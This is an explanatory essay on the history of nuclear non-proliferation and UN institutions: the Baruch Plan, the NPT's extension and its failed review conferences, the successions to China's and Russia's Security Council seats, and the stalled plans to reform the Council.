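The UN Charter has no rules about nuclear weapons. The first attempt to write some, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. It would have put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership and stopped any country from vetoing the punishment of violators. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 instead left the weapons with the states that already had them. The treaty had a trial period of 25 years, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent.

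### How the Baruch Plan died

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own all nuclear raw materials and the plants that processed them, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. An earlier American report had proposed most of this. According to the US Department of Energy, Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

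The Soviet Union answered that summer with a draft convention that put disarmament first. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of ratification, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto over any system of control. The United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, would have had to disarm before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was building. The American proposal would have let the United States keep its bombs while other countries handed their mines and plants to the new authority.

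Soviet diplomats also objected to the voting rules. They called the authority a trust that the United States would dominate, because Washington could always count on a majority, and they complained that it would punish violations without going through the Security Council. Their concern about the majority was reasonable. The Soviet Union had also insisted on a veto when it joined the UN a year earlier, and the plan would have required it to give up that veto for the most powerful weapon in the world.

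Better diplomacy might not have produced an agreement. Time's *The Inflexibles* reports that Baruch reacted with outrage to even small suggested changes, and that most of the commission resisted his demand for an immediate vote. But Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

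The Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch Plan in the Security Council on 22 June 1948. Van der Merwe and Hadshar date the veto to 30 December 1946, but on that day the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where nine members later voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it.

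The American government had expected to lose the vote. In its instructions to the UN delegation, the State Department (1948) called a favourable Soviet vote "unlikely" and said the debate should show the world how sound the majority's proposals were. After the vote, the Council sent the plan to the General Assembly, which had no power to impose it.

### The bargain of 1968

Ireland and other countries had called for an agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1950s. The superpowers took longer to decide how much the spread threatened them, according to Gibbons (2021), and began drafting a treaty only in the mid-1960s. In 1968 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast as many as 28 nuclear powers, according to Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001).

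*The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (Horovitz and Schneider, 2026) separates the treaty's strategic core from the promises that negotiators added to it. At the core, a state gives up nuclear weapons because it expects other states to do the same, and the five nuclear-weapon states benefit because few others acquire the weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the other parties' civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The added promises were a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a commitment to work towards disarmament.

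Unlike the Baruch Plan, the treaty contains no penalties. Koremenos (2011) calls this omission striking because the parties had good reason to worry about cheating. She thinks governments deliberately left punishment out to keep some flexibility, while understanding that violators might be punished anyway. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a response, a power Baruch had wanted to remove.

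Because Article IX fixes the cut-off at 1 January 1967, a country that tests its first weapon later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its weapons. South Africa joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1991, after dismantling its small arsenal. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, although India has won an exemption from the rules against nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty.

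Changing that date, or anything else in the treaty, requires an amendment under Article VIII. Each nuclear-weapon state can veto an amendment, and so can every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the amendment is circulated. The board has 35 seats and its membership changes from year to year, so up to about thirty other governments hold a temporary veto. The table follows the treaty text published by UNODA.

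| Step | What it needs with 191 parties | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties call a conference on an amendment | Requests from 64 parties | 128 parties, by not asking |
| The conference approves the amendment | 96 votes, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA board | One nuclear-weapon state, one party on the board, or any 96 parties |
| The amendment takes effect | 96 ratifications, including the same states | The same states |
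| A party leaves | Three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, with reasons | Nobody |

Unlike a Charter amendment, even a successful one binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

Article X set a much lower threshold for deciding how long the treaty would last. After 25 years, a conference would decide by a simple majority of the parties whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods, and the nuclear-weapon states would have no veto.

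### Why 25 years?

The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 had no end date. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, traces the 25-year limit to America's European allies, who felt that the treaty targeted them. A West German official feared that it would keep German industry from keeping up with modern technology. Some allies did not want to promise to do without nuclear weapons for longer than their alliance with the United States might last. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, said that putting future generations in an "iron corset" would risk bursting it. The Swiss government, which was not an ally, thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in such a fast-developing field.

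Supporters of a treaty with no end date replied, with good reason, that if states knew when the treaty would end, they would feel pressure to have nuclear weapons by then.

Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for any state that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected this because it made leaving too easy. The compromise left the decision on renewal to all the parties together, after a period about as long as the nuclear age so far. West Germany would have preferred five to ten years.

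### Koremenos's model of temporary agreements

Koremenos uses this dispute to illustrate a general theory of why states sign agreements for a limited time. In her model, two states know how much they will gain from an agreement in total, but not how the gain will split between them. They can find out only by trying it. Their results in each period are:

First state: Y₁ = b₁ + (m + e) + u₁

Second state: Y₂ = b₂ + (g − m − e) + u₂

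Here b is what a state expects without an agreement, g is the total gain, and m is the share that the first state expects. The term e is the difference between the expected split and the real one, and it is fixed when the agreement begins. The term u is ordinary luck, or noise, which changes every period.

In her simulations b is 20 for both states and g is 8, so each expects to gain 4. If e is 2, the first state gains 6 per period and the second only 2. Under a permanent agreement, the second state must accept this split or break its word, which also carries a penalty. Under a short agreement, the two can renegotiate at expiry and return to a split of roughly 4 each. Renegotiating lowers gains by 0.5, but states in the model dislike risk, so both may want this insurance before they know which of them will need it. The insurance is worth more when they are more uncertain about e.

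However, the states can correct the split only if they know what it is. If the first state gets 26 in the first period, the agreement may have favoured it (20 + 4 + 2), or the split may be even and the state may have had a lucky year. The more luck, or noise, affects the results, the less the states learn from one period and the less they gain by renegotiating. In the simulations, they switch from a permanent agreement to a temporary one as uncertainty about the split grows, and back to a permanent one as noise grows. In a version with unlimited periods, more noise means a longer first term, because the states need more time to learn.

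A short treaty term protects states from being stuck with a bad bargain, but it also requires them to negotiate again, perhaps before they know enough to do so well.

The model explains why the two classes of state wanted different terms in 1967. The nuclear-weapon states had little to lose, but other states could lose badly if they gave up the bomb and their neighbours did not. Koremenos also finds that over the 25 years the parties learned that trade in civilian nuclear technology could flourish under inspection and that the treaty did not prevent European integration, as Italy had feared it would. She adds that Germany's economy, rather than Britain's bombs, turned out to matter for integration.

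Koremenos admits that one case cannot test her main hypothesis, that states use limited terms more when uncertainty is greater. She tested it on a random sample of agreements in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) and found that they do. According to Onderco, about half of security treaties have a limited term, and the average is five years, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial term of 25 years was unusually long.

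The model fits the economic worries of 1967 better than the security ones. A country can learn within a couple of decades what inspections cost, but it can't learn once and for all whether a neighbour will seek the bomb or an ally will keep its promises. For uncertainty that keeps returning, Koremenos suggests a series of short agreements or, when there are many parties, an institution like the IMF that can adjust the terms.

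She also assumes that the states' relative bargaining power stays the same, so that a second negotiation restores the original split. She acknowledges that in practice a state that has done better than expected may be able to keep its advantage. Risk-averse states would then have less reason to plan a renegotiation.

### The 1995 extension

Bargaining power had changed by 1995. The Soviet Union had dissolved, and the United States led the campaign to make the treaty permanent. European allies had dropped their objections, partly because the United States had given them military assistance and protection. Onderco explains that opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Critics of extension complained that the nuclear-weapon states had done too little to disarm.

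Opponents of permanence had several alternatives. A "red-light" extension would start a new fixed period automatically unless a majority voted to stop it. A "green-light" extension would continue the treaty only if a majority voted for another period. A conditional extension would depend on progress towards disarmament.

Koremenos reports that interviews with participants suggest essentially every government wanted the treaty to continue in some form. They mainly debated whether to make it permanent or renew it every 25 years. Canada argued that a permanent treaty would hold the nuclear-weapon states permanently to their promise to disarm, and this argument prevailed. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May without a vote, according to UNODA. The decision, reprinted by America's Best History, relied on the fact that "a majority exists" for permanence, so opponents did not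 have to endorse it.

In return, the non-nuclear states got a stronger review process and a list of disarmament goals, which included finishing a nuclear test-ban treaty by 1996. Governments finished the treaty that year, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States has not ratified it. Arab states also won a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no such zone exists.

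Critics have complained ever since that the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage for promises. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), many of those states regard the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament commitments as "hollow words", and some have turned to a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

The non-nuclear states had real leverage, but it was awkward to use. They depend on one another's restraint, so a threat to let the treaty lapse would have endangered them as much as anyone. The complaint is stronger if the alternative was another fixed term. A second 25-year term would have ended in 2020, when the nuclear-weapon states would again have needed the votes of a majority they could not veto. But governments might have spent the years before 2020 preparing for the treaty to end, as supporters of an unlimited treaty had feared in the 1960s.

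The treaty had something close to the renewal clause that the UN Charter lacked, and the majority of states used it to make an unequal arrangement permanent. Most of these states valued the treaty too much to risk losing it, as the nuclear-weapon states knew.

### Who got the bomb?

More than 20 states have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect in 1970, according to Horovitz and Schneider. Of these, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. Israel and the original five bring the total to nine, far fewer than the 28 that American officials thought possible in 1968.

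American security guarantees also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons by giving countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own, so nobody can know how much the treaty would have achieved without them. The two also reinforced each other, because allies were more comfortable relying on American protection when their neighbours were not building bombs either.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, gave notice in March 1993 and suspended that notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and said only one more day had to pass before it was out. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether North Korea lawfully left. An older UNODA summary leaves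 it out of a count of 188 parties, while today's usual figure of 191 includes it.

### The failed conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. They try to agree on a final document by consensus, which gives every delegation a veto. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, one of the unkept promises of 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

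The 2026 conference met in New York after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, including nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. The American government and several allies justified the war as a way to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many other governments condemned it as an unlawful attack by two nuclear-armed states on a country that had none.

The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a very short draft after only ten days, hoping to avoid the usual disputes. Delegations put their own demands back in. His final version still stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept the sentence, and objected that Do had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks. Do withdrew the draft on 22 May,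 so neither government had to block it in public.

Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should stop focusing on regional issues, because a single regional issue had caused the deadlock each time. This would be hard to arrange. Horovitz and Schneider point out that everyone wants a more efficient process, but nobody is willing to give up their own complaints or their power to block a text. They also think it impossible to say whether Russia or China would have blocked the 2026 document if Iran and the United States had agreed.

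### Is the treaty still working?

Do called a third failure "disastrous". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026).

Horovitz and Schneider make the best case for calm. They consider the conferences a poor measure of the treaty's health, because delegates argue mostly about disarmament and regional conflicts, while governments stay in the treaty to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. When the 2026 talks collapsed, delegations defended the treaty in their closing statements. No American ally is known to have decided to build a bomb, and Horovitz and Schneider find no evidence that the European states now debating the question have begun technical preparations.

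Others are less sure that the treaty can do without a working review process. Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) calls that process the best way to deal with problems such as nuclear build-ups, but warns that the process is becoming irrelevant. In late November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

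Events outside the conference are more worrying. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for a Russian promise to respect its borders, and Russia later invaded. China is expanding its arsenal quickly. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its own and no longer disclose how many warheads it has. These events might reasonably make a government doubt that giving up the bomb had made it safer.

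Horovitz and Schneider think two trends could destroy the treaty if they intensify. Russia and China might increasingly use their nuclear weapons to shield wars of conquest, and the United States might stop giving its allies credible protection. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany are already discussing whether their countries might need nuclear options of their own. The United States now allows South Korea to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian use, which would shorten the time South Korea would need to make a weapon.

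The countries discussing whether to acquire nuclear weapons accepted an inferior legal status under the treaty because an ally promised to defend them, and they may reconsider if they stop believing that promise. They are mostly not the countries that complain loudest about the treaty's inequality.

The 1995 decision to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent secured the legal position of the five nuclear-weapon states, but any other party can still leave. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argues that Germany could in some circumstances withdraw lawfully, even though it also renounced nuclear weapons in the treaty that settled its reunification. It could leave and build a bomb, or offer to stay in return for firmer security guarantees.

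## Who inherits a permanent seat: China in 1971 and Russia in 1991

Two of the Security Council's five permanent seats have changed hands, both without a Charter amendment. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the communist government in Beijing, which had ruled nearly all of the country for 22 years. In December 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat without a vote, days after helping to abolish the Soviet Union.

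### Same state or new state?

When a revolution replaces a state's government, the state itself continues, along with its treaties and UN membership. The UN only has to decide whose delegates may represent the state. It does this by examining their credentials, the documents in which a government names its representatives.

When part of a country breaks away, the remainder normally counts as the same state with less land. Lawyers call it the continuing state, and it keeps its UN membership. The part that left is a successor state and must apply to join. Admission requires a recommendation from the Security Council, which a permanent member can veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. If a country breaks up completely, every part is a successor state and must apply.

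In 1947, after the partition of India, the UN's legal committee set out the general principle that a member keeps its membership when its constitution or borders change, and loses it only on "its extinction as a legal person internationally recognized as such". The committee also said that the UN had to judge each case on its merits. The cases below come mostly from *Correspondents' Agora* (Degan, Bring, Malone and Blum, 1993), an exchange of letters in a law journal, and from the legal scholar Joris van de Riet's *No, Russia Can (Still) Not be Removed From the UN Security Council* (2023).

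| Break-up | Kept the UN membership | Had to apply |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1947 | India | Pakistan |
| Pakistan, 1971 | Pakistan | Bangladesh |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Russia | Twelve other republics (Ukraine and Belarus were already members) |
| Yugoslavia, 1991–1992 | Nobody | All five new states |
| Czechoslovakia, 1992 | Nobody | The Czech Republic and Slovakia |
| Serbia and Montenegro, 2006 | Serbia | Montenegro |

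### Two decades of delay over China

Mao Zedong's communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949 and founded the People's Republic of China. Chiang Kai-shek's defeated government, the Republic of China, moved to Taiwan and kept the UN seat that Roosevelt had obtained for it as a wartime ally. Each government claimed to represent all of China, so both claimed the country's single UN membership.

At first the United States and its allies could outvote Beijing's supporters. In January 1950 the Security Council rejected a Soviet motion to unseat Chiang's delegate by six votes to three, which led to the Soviet boycott that year. From 1951 to 1960 the General Assembly voted each year not to consider who should represent China. But the majority shrank as new states joined, and in 1960 the vote was only 42 to 34.

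The United States then found a stronger way to keep Beijing out. Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", and the Assembly can add to the list of such questions by a simple majority. In 1961 it resolved that any change in China's representation was an important question. Beijing's opponents could now block it with just over a third of the votes, as long as a simple majority kept the rule in place. In 1970 the Assembly voted 51 to 49 to seat Beijing, but the proposal failed because it fell short of two-thirds.

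By 1971 the UN had 131 members, more than twice as many as in 1950, and several Western governments had recently recognised Beijing. President Nixon had announced a visit to China. The United States had stopped trying to keep Beijing out, and proposed giving it the permanent seat while Taiwan kept an ordinary seat in the Assembly. The plan relied on the two-thirds rule to block a rival proposal to expel Taiwan's delegation.

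On 25 October the Assembly refused to treat the matter as an important question, by 59 votes to 55 with 15 abstentions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If three governments had switched sides, the rule would have survived. The Assembly then voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to adopt Resolution 2758, which seated Beijing. The secretary-general reported the result to the Security Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971). Britain, France and the Soviet Union voted for the resolution, and the United States voted against it. The American plan for two seats never came to a vote.

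Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so 74 votes would have been enough even under the old rule. The procedural vote may still have mattered, because some governments probably moved to the winning side once they saw which it was.

### Why nobody could veto the change

Expelling one member and admitting another would each have required a recommendation from the Security Council, where Chiang's delegate had a veto. The General Assembly avoided both procedures by treating the question as one of who represented China. The Security Council followed the Assembly's decision, and Beijing's delegates took their seat there in November 1971.

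The Council could have reached the same result under its own rules. *Removing Russia from the Security Council* (2022), by the lawyer Thomas Grant, explains that a dispute over a delegate's credentials is a procedural matter, so nine members can decide it and no permanent member can veto the decision.

Grant also complains that nobody gave a rigorous legal basis for the 1971 decision, which in effect expelled Taiwan. Van de Riet answers that two governments were claiming to represent one state, and that only Beijing controlled most of its territory and people. Van de Riet seems right about who should have represented China, but Grant has a point about Taiwan, whose people lost their only representation at the UN through a procedure for checking delegates' credentials.

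This problem lies behind the current dispute over the resolution's meaning. The UN General Assembly's *Restoration of the lawful rights of the People's Republic of China* (1971) recognised Beijing's representatives as China's only legitimate ones and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, but did not name Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs nevertheless regards the matter as settled "politically, legally and procedurally", and Beijing argues that Taiwan, as part of China, has no right to separate representation. The United States replies that the resolution decided who represents China, but not who has sovereignty over Taiwan or whether Taiwan can take part in UN bodies.

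The American reading fits the text better, since the Assembly was choosing between two governments and did not need to decide where China's borders were. But UN officials have mostly acted on Beijing's reading, and cited the resolution in rejecting a Taiwanese membership application in 2007. A reading more sympathetic to Taiwan would not get it into the UN, because China can veto new members. It would matter more in agencies such as the World Health Organization, where China has no veto.

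### A letter from Yeltsin

On 8 December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed that the Soviet Union was "ceasing its existence as a subject of international law", according to the American Bar Association's *How did the Soviet Union's permanent seat end up in the hands*. Eight days later Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said that Russia intended to keep the Soviet seat. On 21 December eleven republics met at Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, where they confirmed that the Soviet Union had ended and declared their support for Russia's "continuance" of the Soviet UN membership, including the permanent seat.

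Yeltsin wrote to the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, on 24 December, informing him that the Soviet Union's membership "is being continued by the Russian Federation" rather than asking for the seat. Pérez de Cuéllar circulated the letter, and van de Riet reports that no member objected. The Soviet ambassador, Yuli Vorontsov, became the Russian ambassador and had a new nameplate by the end of the month.

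In October 1991 The Christian Science Monitor's *A UN Dilemma* raised the possibility that Russia would have to challenge a reformed Soviet Union for the seat, much as Beijing had challenged Taipei for twenty years. Russia ended up securing the seat in about a week. On 31 January 1992 Yeltsin joined the other leaders at the Council's first summit. Britain's prime minister, John Major, who had called the meeting, thought its timing "particularly apt" partly because Russia had just taken the seat, according to a speech in the John Major Archive.

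According to the American Bar Association, an American official admitted in late December 1991 that "the less said the better" about the Soviet seat. Plans to reform the Security Council were gaining support, and a debate on the Soviet seat could have spread to the other permanent seats. Britain and France were especially wary of giving the seat to a commonwealth of former Soviet republics, because others might then have pressed them to merge their own seats into one for the European Community.

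The permanent members were also worried about security. Throughout 1991, American officials had feared what one of them called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons" (National Security Archive, 2021), and Russia held most of the Soviet arsenal. An empty seat would also have raised a legal problem. The Charter requires the concurring votes of the permanent members, so it would have been unclear whether the Council could adopt anything while one of them did not exist.

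### Yehuda Blum's objection

Yehuda Blum, a law professor and former Israeli ambassador to the UN, accepted that Russia's takeover of the Soviet seat was "the only politically practical and desirable result". But he argued that it broke the Charter's requirements and the UN's own practice. Russia claimed to be the same state as the Soviet Union, yet it had joined other republics in formally ending the Soviet Union as a legal person. Under the 1947 principle, the Soviet Union's membership should have ended too.

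Blum also notes, according to Van de Riet, that Russia first presented itself as a successor to the Soviet Union and then changed its wording to "continuing", which gave it a better claim to the seat. If every republic except Russia had seceded, leaving Russia as the remainder of the Soviet Union, the borders would have been the same but the republics might have avoided the difficulty.

The replies to Blum rest on consent, the looseness of the law and later practice. M. Kelly Malone, a New York lawyer who had advised Croatia's UN mission, argued in *Correspondents' Agora* that the Alma-Ata agreement gave Russia a legal basis to continue the membership. This argument is not fully convincing, since eleven republics cannot decide who holds a seat in an organisation with more than 160 members, but their agreement did mean that no rival claimant appeared.

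Ove Bring, an adviser to Sweden's foreign ministry, took the more radical view that the law contained no working rule for telling a continuing state from a successor. In his view, governments make claims and other governments accept or reject them. They accepted Russia's claim because of its territory, population, political representativeness and "nuclear bargaining power". In *Treaty Succession and Related Issues* (Williamson, 1992), the State Department's legal adviser called the related rules on inheriting treaties unsettled and suggested that one might speak of "the lack of" law.

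The International Court of Justice described Russia as the state continuing the Soviet Union's legal personality in orders of 2008 and 2022, which van de Riet cites. Blum seems right that the UN skipped a step, but the other members have accepted the result for so long that his criticism has little practical effect.

### Why did Yugoslavia lose its place?

Croatia and Slovenia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991, and Bosnia and Macedonia followed. Serbia and Montenegro formed a new federation in April 1992 and claimed to continue Yugoslavia's UN membership, as Russia had done with the Soviet Union's four months earlier.

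A European Community arbitration commission, led by the French judge Robert Badinter, rejected this claim. It found that Yugoslavia had dissolved rather than lost territory to secession, so all the new states were successors and none could claim the UN membership alone. In September 1992 the Security Council and the General Assembly told the federation of Serbia and Montenegro to apply as a new member and barred it from the Assembly's work.

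After the decision, Yugoslavia's old flag still flew outside the UN and its delegates kept their nameplate. The UN's legal counsel said that the Assembly had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership. Blum asked how a state could be told to join an organisation it had not left. He attributed the contradiction to a compromise between the United States, which had wanted to suspend Yugoslavia, and Russia and China, which had opposed this. Serbia and Montenegro applied for membership after President Slobodan Milošević fell from power, and the UN admitted it on 1 November 2000.

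The best legal distinction between the Russian and Yugoslav cases is consent. The Soviet republics supported Russia's claim, while the Yugoslav republics were at war and contested Serbia's. The UN's lawyers gave this reason, writing that there was "no agreement among the immediate successors" of Yugoslavia.

Size is a weaker distinction between the two cases. Russia had about three-quarters of the Soviet Union's land and half its people, while Serbia and Montenegro had roughly 40% of Yugoslavia's land and 44% of its people. But Pakistan kept its UN membership in 1971 after losing more than half its population to Bangladesh.

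The law also doesn't explain the timing. In September 1991, three months after Croatia and Slovenia had declared independence, the Assembly seated Yugoslavia's delegation without objection. Blum attributed the Assembly's later change of position to revulsion at the atrocities in Bosnia. The result is also odd if the test is whether a state has ceased to exist, because the Soviet republics had declared that their union no longer existed, while the government in Belgrade insisted that Yugoslavia still did.

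The consent of the other former Soviet republics made Russia's takeover of the Soviet seat easier to defend, but convenience probably decided both Russia's case and Yugoslavia's. The great powers needed somebody in the Soviet seat. Yugoslavia had no veto, and keeping it out of the General Assembly was an easy way to punish its leaders.

### Ukraine's challenge since 2022

Ukraine's ambassador told the Security Council in February 2022 that Russia had occupied its seat since 1991 in breach of the Charter. Ukraine's foreign ministry set out the full case that December in its *Statement of the MFA of Ukraine* (2022). The ministry called Russia a "usurper" that had never gone through UN admission, unlike the Czech Republic and Slovakia. It added that Ukraine's parliament never ratified the Alma-Ata agreement, and that the agreement could not replace the Charter anyway.

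Ukraine's conduct before then is the main difficulty. It signed the Alma-Ata decision and raised no objection for thirty years. In an earlier article, *No, Russia cannot be removed from the UN Security Council* (2022), van de Riet compares this with the Council's practice on abstentions, which the International Court of Justice accepted although it contradicted the Charter's wording. Ukraine had also sued Russia in that court in 2022 under the Genocide Convention. The Soviet Union had ratified the convention but Russia never had, so Ukraine's case depended on Russia being the same state as the Soviet Union.

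Grant, who wants Russia removed, rejects Ukraine's argument for another reason. If Russia never held the seat lawfully, every resolution that needed its vote and every veto it cast since 1991 would be in doubt. He proposes instead that Russia received the seat as part of a bargain in which it promised to respect its neighbours' borders, and that it lost its right to the seat by invading Ukraine. Another state could then present credentials for the Soviet seat. In a second article for Opinio Juris (2022), he names Ukraine and Belarus as possible claimants because both were Soviet republics and founding members of the UN.

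Grant's bargain avoids the problem of past votes, but the republics attached no such condition when they supported Russia's membership. Van de Riet also doubts that Ukraine could continue the Soviet Union, since the UN had always treated them as two separate members. Removing Russia by rejecting its credentials would amount to expelling it without the Security Council recommendation that the Charter requires. Grant can cite one precedent. In 1974, after a veto had prevented South Africa's expulsion, the Assembly excluded its apartheid government by rejecting its credentials, but many lawyers consider that decision improper.

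Russia would surely insist that its removal was a question of substance and try to veto it. A determined majority might overrule Russia, as the Council overruled Chiang's delegate in 1950 over the invitation to Beijing. Finding nine willing governments would be harder. Brazil, India, China and Gabon declined to condemn Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory in a 2022 Council vote. Van de Riet expects China in particular to see a creative rereading of the membership list as a threat to its own seat. Just Security's *United Nations Response Options to Russia's Aggression*, by the former UN lawyer Larry Johnson, lists a challenge to Russia's seat among the "rabbit holes" that Ukraine's supporters should avoid.

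### The names in Article 23

Article 23 still lists both seats under their 1945 names. Neither Beijing nor Moscow has tried to correct this, and Inter Press Service (2022) raises the possibility that they fear failing to win two-thirds of the Assembly. They also have little to gain, because the outdated names do them no harm and an amendment to replace them would invite other governments to propose new names.

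The Chinese and Soviet permanent seats survived a revolution, the dissolution of a state and the end of Soviet communism because no government with a veto wanted to reopen the list of permanent members. In 1971 nobody proposed that China should lose its seat. The United States was still defending Taiwan's place in the General Assembly, but had already accepted that Beijing should have the permanent seat.

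When founders entrench a privilege for a state, it passes to whoever later controls that state, including people the founders would never have chosen. Roosevelt wanted a friendly China on the Security Council, and the seat he obtained for it now belongs to a government whose troops fought Americans in Korea.

The transfer of China's seat to the government in Beijing brought the Council closer to the real distribution of power, and it took a single Assembly vote. But a seat can change hands this way only when rival governments claim to represent the same state. India, Japan and Brazil can't gain permanent seats this way because they have no existing one to claim.

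## Attempts to redistribute seats and votes, 1992–2026

Countries without a permanent seat on the UN Security Council have had to ask for new seats. In December 1992 the General Assembly asked members how the Council should change, and a year later it set up a working group open to all of them. As of December 2026, the Council still has five permanent and ten elected members. IMF members have made slightly more progress. They began shifting votes towards emerging economies in 2006, though by much less than those economies have grown.

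### The Razali plan of 1997

Razali Ismail, a Malaysian diplomat and president of the General Assembly, proposed the first detailed plan in March 1997. He wanted a Security Council of 24 members, with five new permanent seats and four new elected ones. Africa, Asia and Latin America would each get one permanent seat, and industrialised countries would get two, which were widely understood to be for Germany and Japan. The new permanent members would have no veto, and a conference would review the arrangement after ten years.

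Under Razali's plan, the Assembly would first vote on the number and type of seats, then choose the countries, and only then adopt a Charter amendment. A government that hoped for a seat could therefore support the plan before it knew which countries would get one. The first vote would also have been easier to win, because it needed only two-thirds of the members voting. If 30 of the UN's 185 members had abstained, 104 votes would have been enough, whereas an amendment needed 124.

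Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and Egypt led the resistance to Razali's plan. Each had a neighbour or regional rival that was likely to get a seat. In November 1998 they and their allies persuaded the Assembly to resolve that no decision on enlarging the Council could pass without the votes of two-thirds of all UN members. That ended the plan, which never came to a vote. The United States, which wanted seats for Germany and Japan but thought 24 members were too many, therefore didn't have to block it.

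### The rival drafts of 2005

The next serious attempt came in 2005, before a summit for the UN's sixtieth anniversary. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil had formed the Group of Four (G4) to support one another's candidacies. The African Union had a common position, the Ezulwini Consensus, and Razali's old opponents now called themselves Uniting for Consensus. Each group submitted a draft resolution.

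| | Group of Four | African Union | Uniting for Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| New permanent seats | Six: two for Africa, two for Asia, one for Latin America, one for Western Europe and others | Six, for the same regions | None |
| Veto for new permanent members | Not until a review 15 years later | Yes, at once | Does not arise |
| New elected seats | Four | Five | Ten, with immediate re-election allowed |
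| Size of the Council | 25 | 26 | 25 |

The G4 could not win without African support, because an amendment needed the votes of 128 of the 191 members, and 53 members were African. If all the African states had stayed away, eleven refusals among the other 138 members would have defeated the draft. The G4 offered a compromise that gave up the immediate veto, but an African Union summit rejected it in August 2005. African governments also disagreed about who would get the continent's two seats, since Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt all wanted one. Holding out for the veto kept them united and let them avoid choosing among the three.

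The five permanent members were divided over the G4 draft, which France co-sponsored and Britain supported. China was determined to deny Japan a permanent seat. The United States wanted Japan to have one but urged members to vote against the G4 plan. Either China or the United States could have blocked an amendment by refusing to ratify it, but none of the drafts came to a vote.

Proposals for new permanent seats stalled in the General Assembly before the permanent five had to decide whether to block them, though China's opposition alone would probably have been fatal in the end. African and Asian states had won their vote in 1963 by asking for elected seats, which many countries could hope to hold in turn. Pakistan could never hold a permanent seat given to India, and the same was true of Italy if the seat went to Germany, or Argentina if it went to Brazil.

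### Negotiations without a text, 2009–2026

Governments moved the discussion into "intergovernmental negotiations" in 2009. These cover five subjects: types of membership, the veto, regional representation, the Council's size and working methods, and its relations with the Assembly. In 2015 the chair circulated a text setting out governments' positions, but the United States, Russia and China declined to add theirs, and members have never negotiated from it line by line.

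In July 2026 the Assembly carried the talks on Security Council reform over to its next session, which *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (IANS, 2026) called an "annual ritual". India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said that 17 rounds had produced no concrete outcome (Pandey, 2026, *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*). China welcomed the decision, and its envoy called the talks "the only legitimate platform" for the subject and insisted on consensus (Xinhua, 2026, *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform*).

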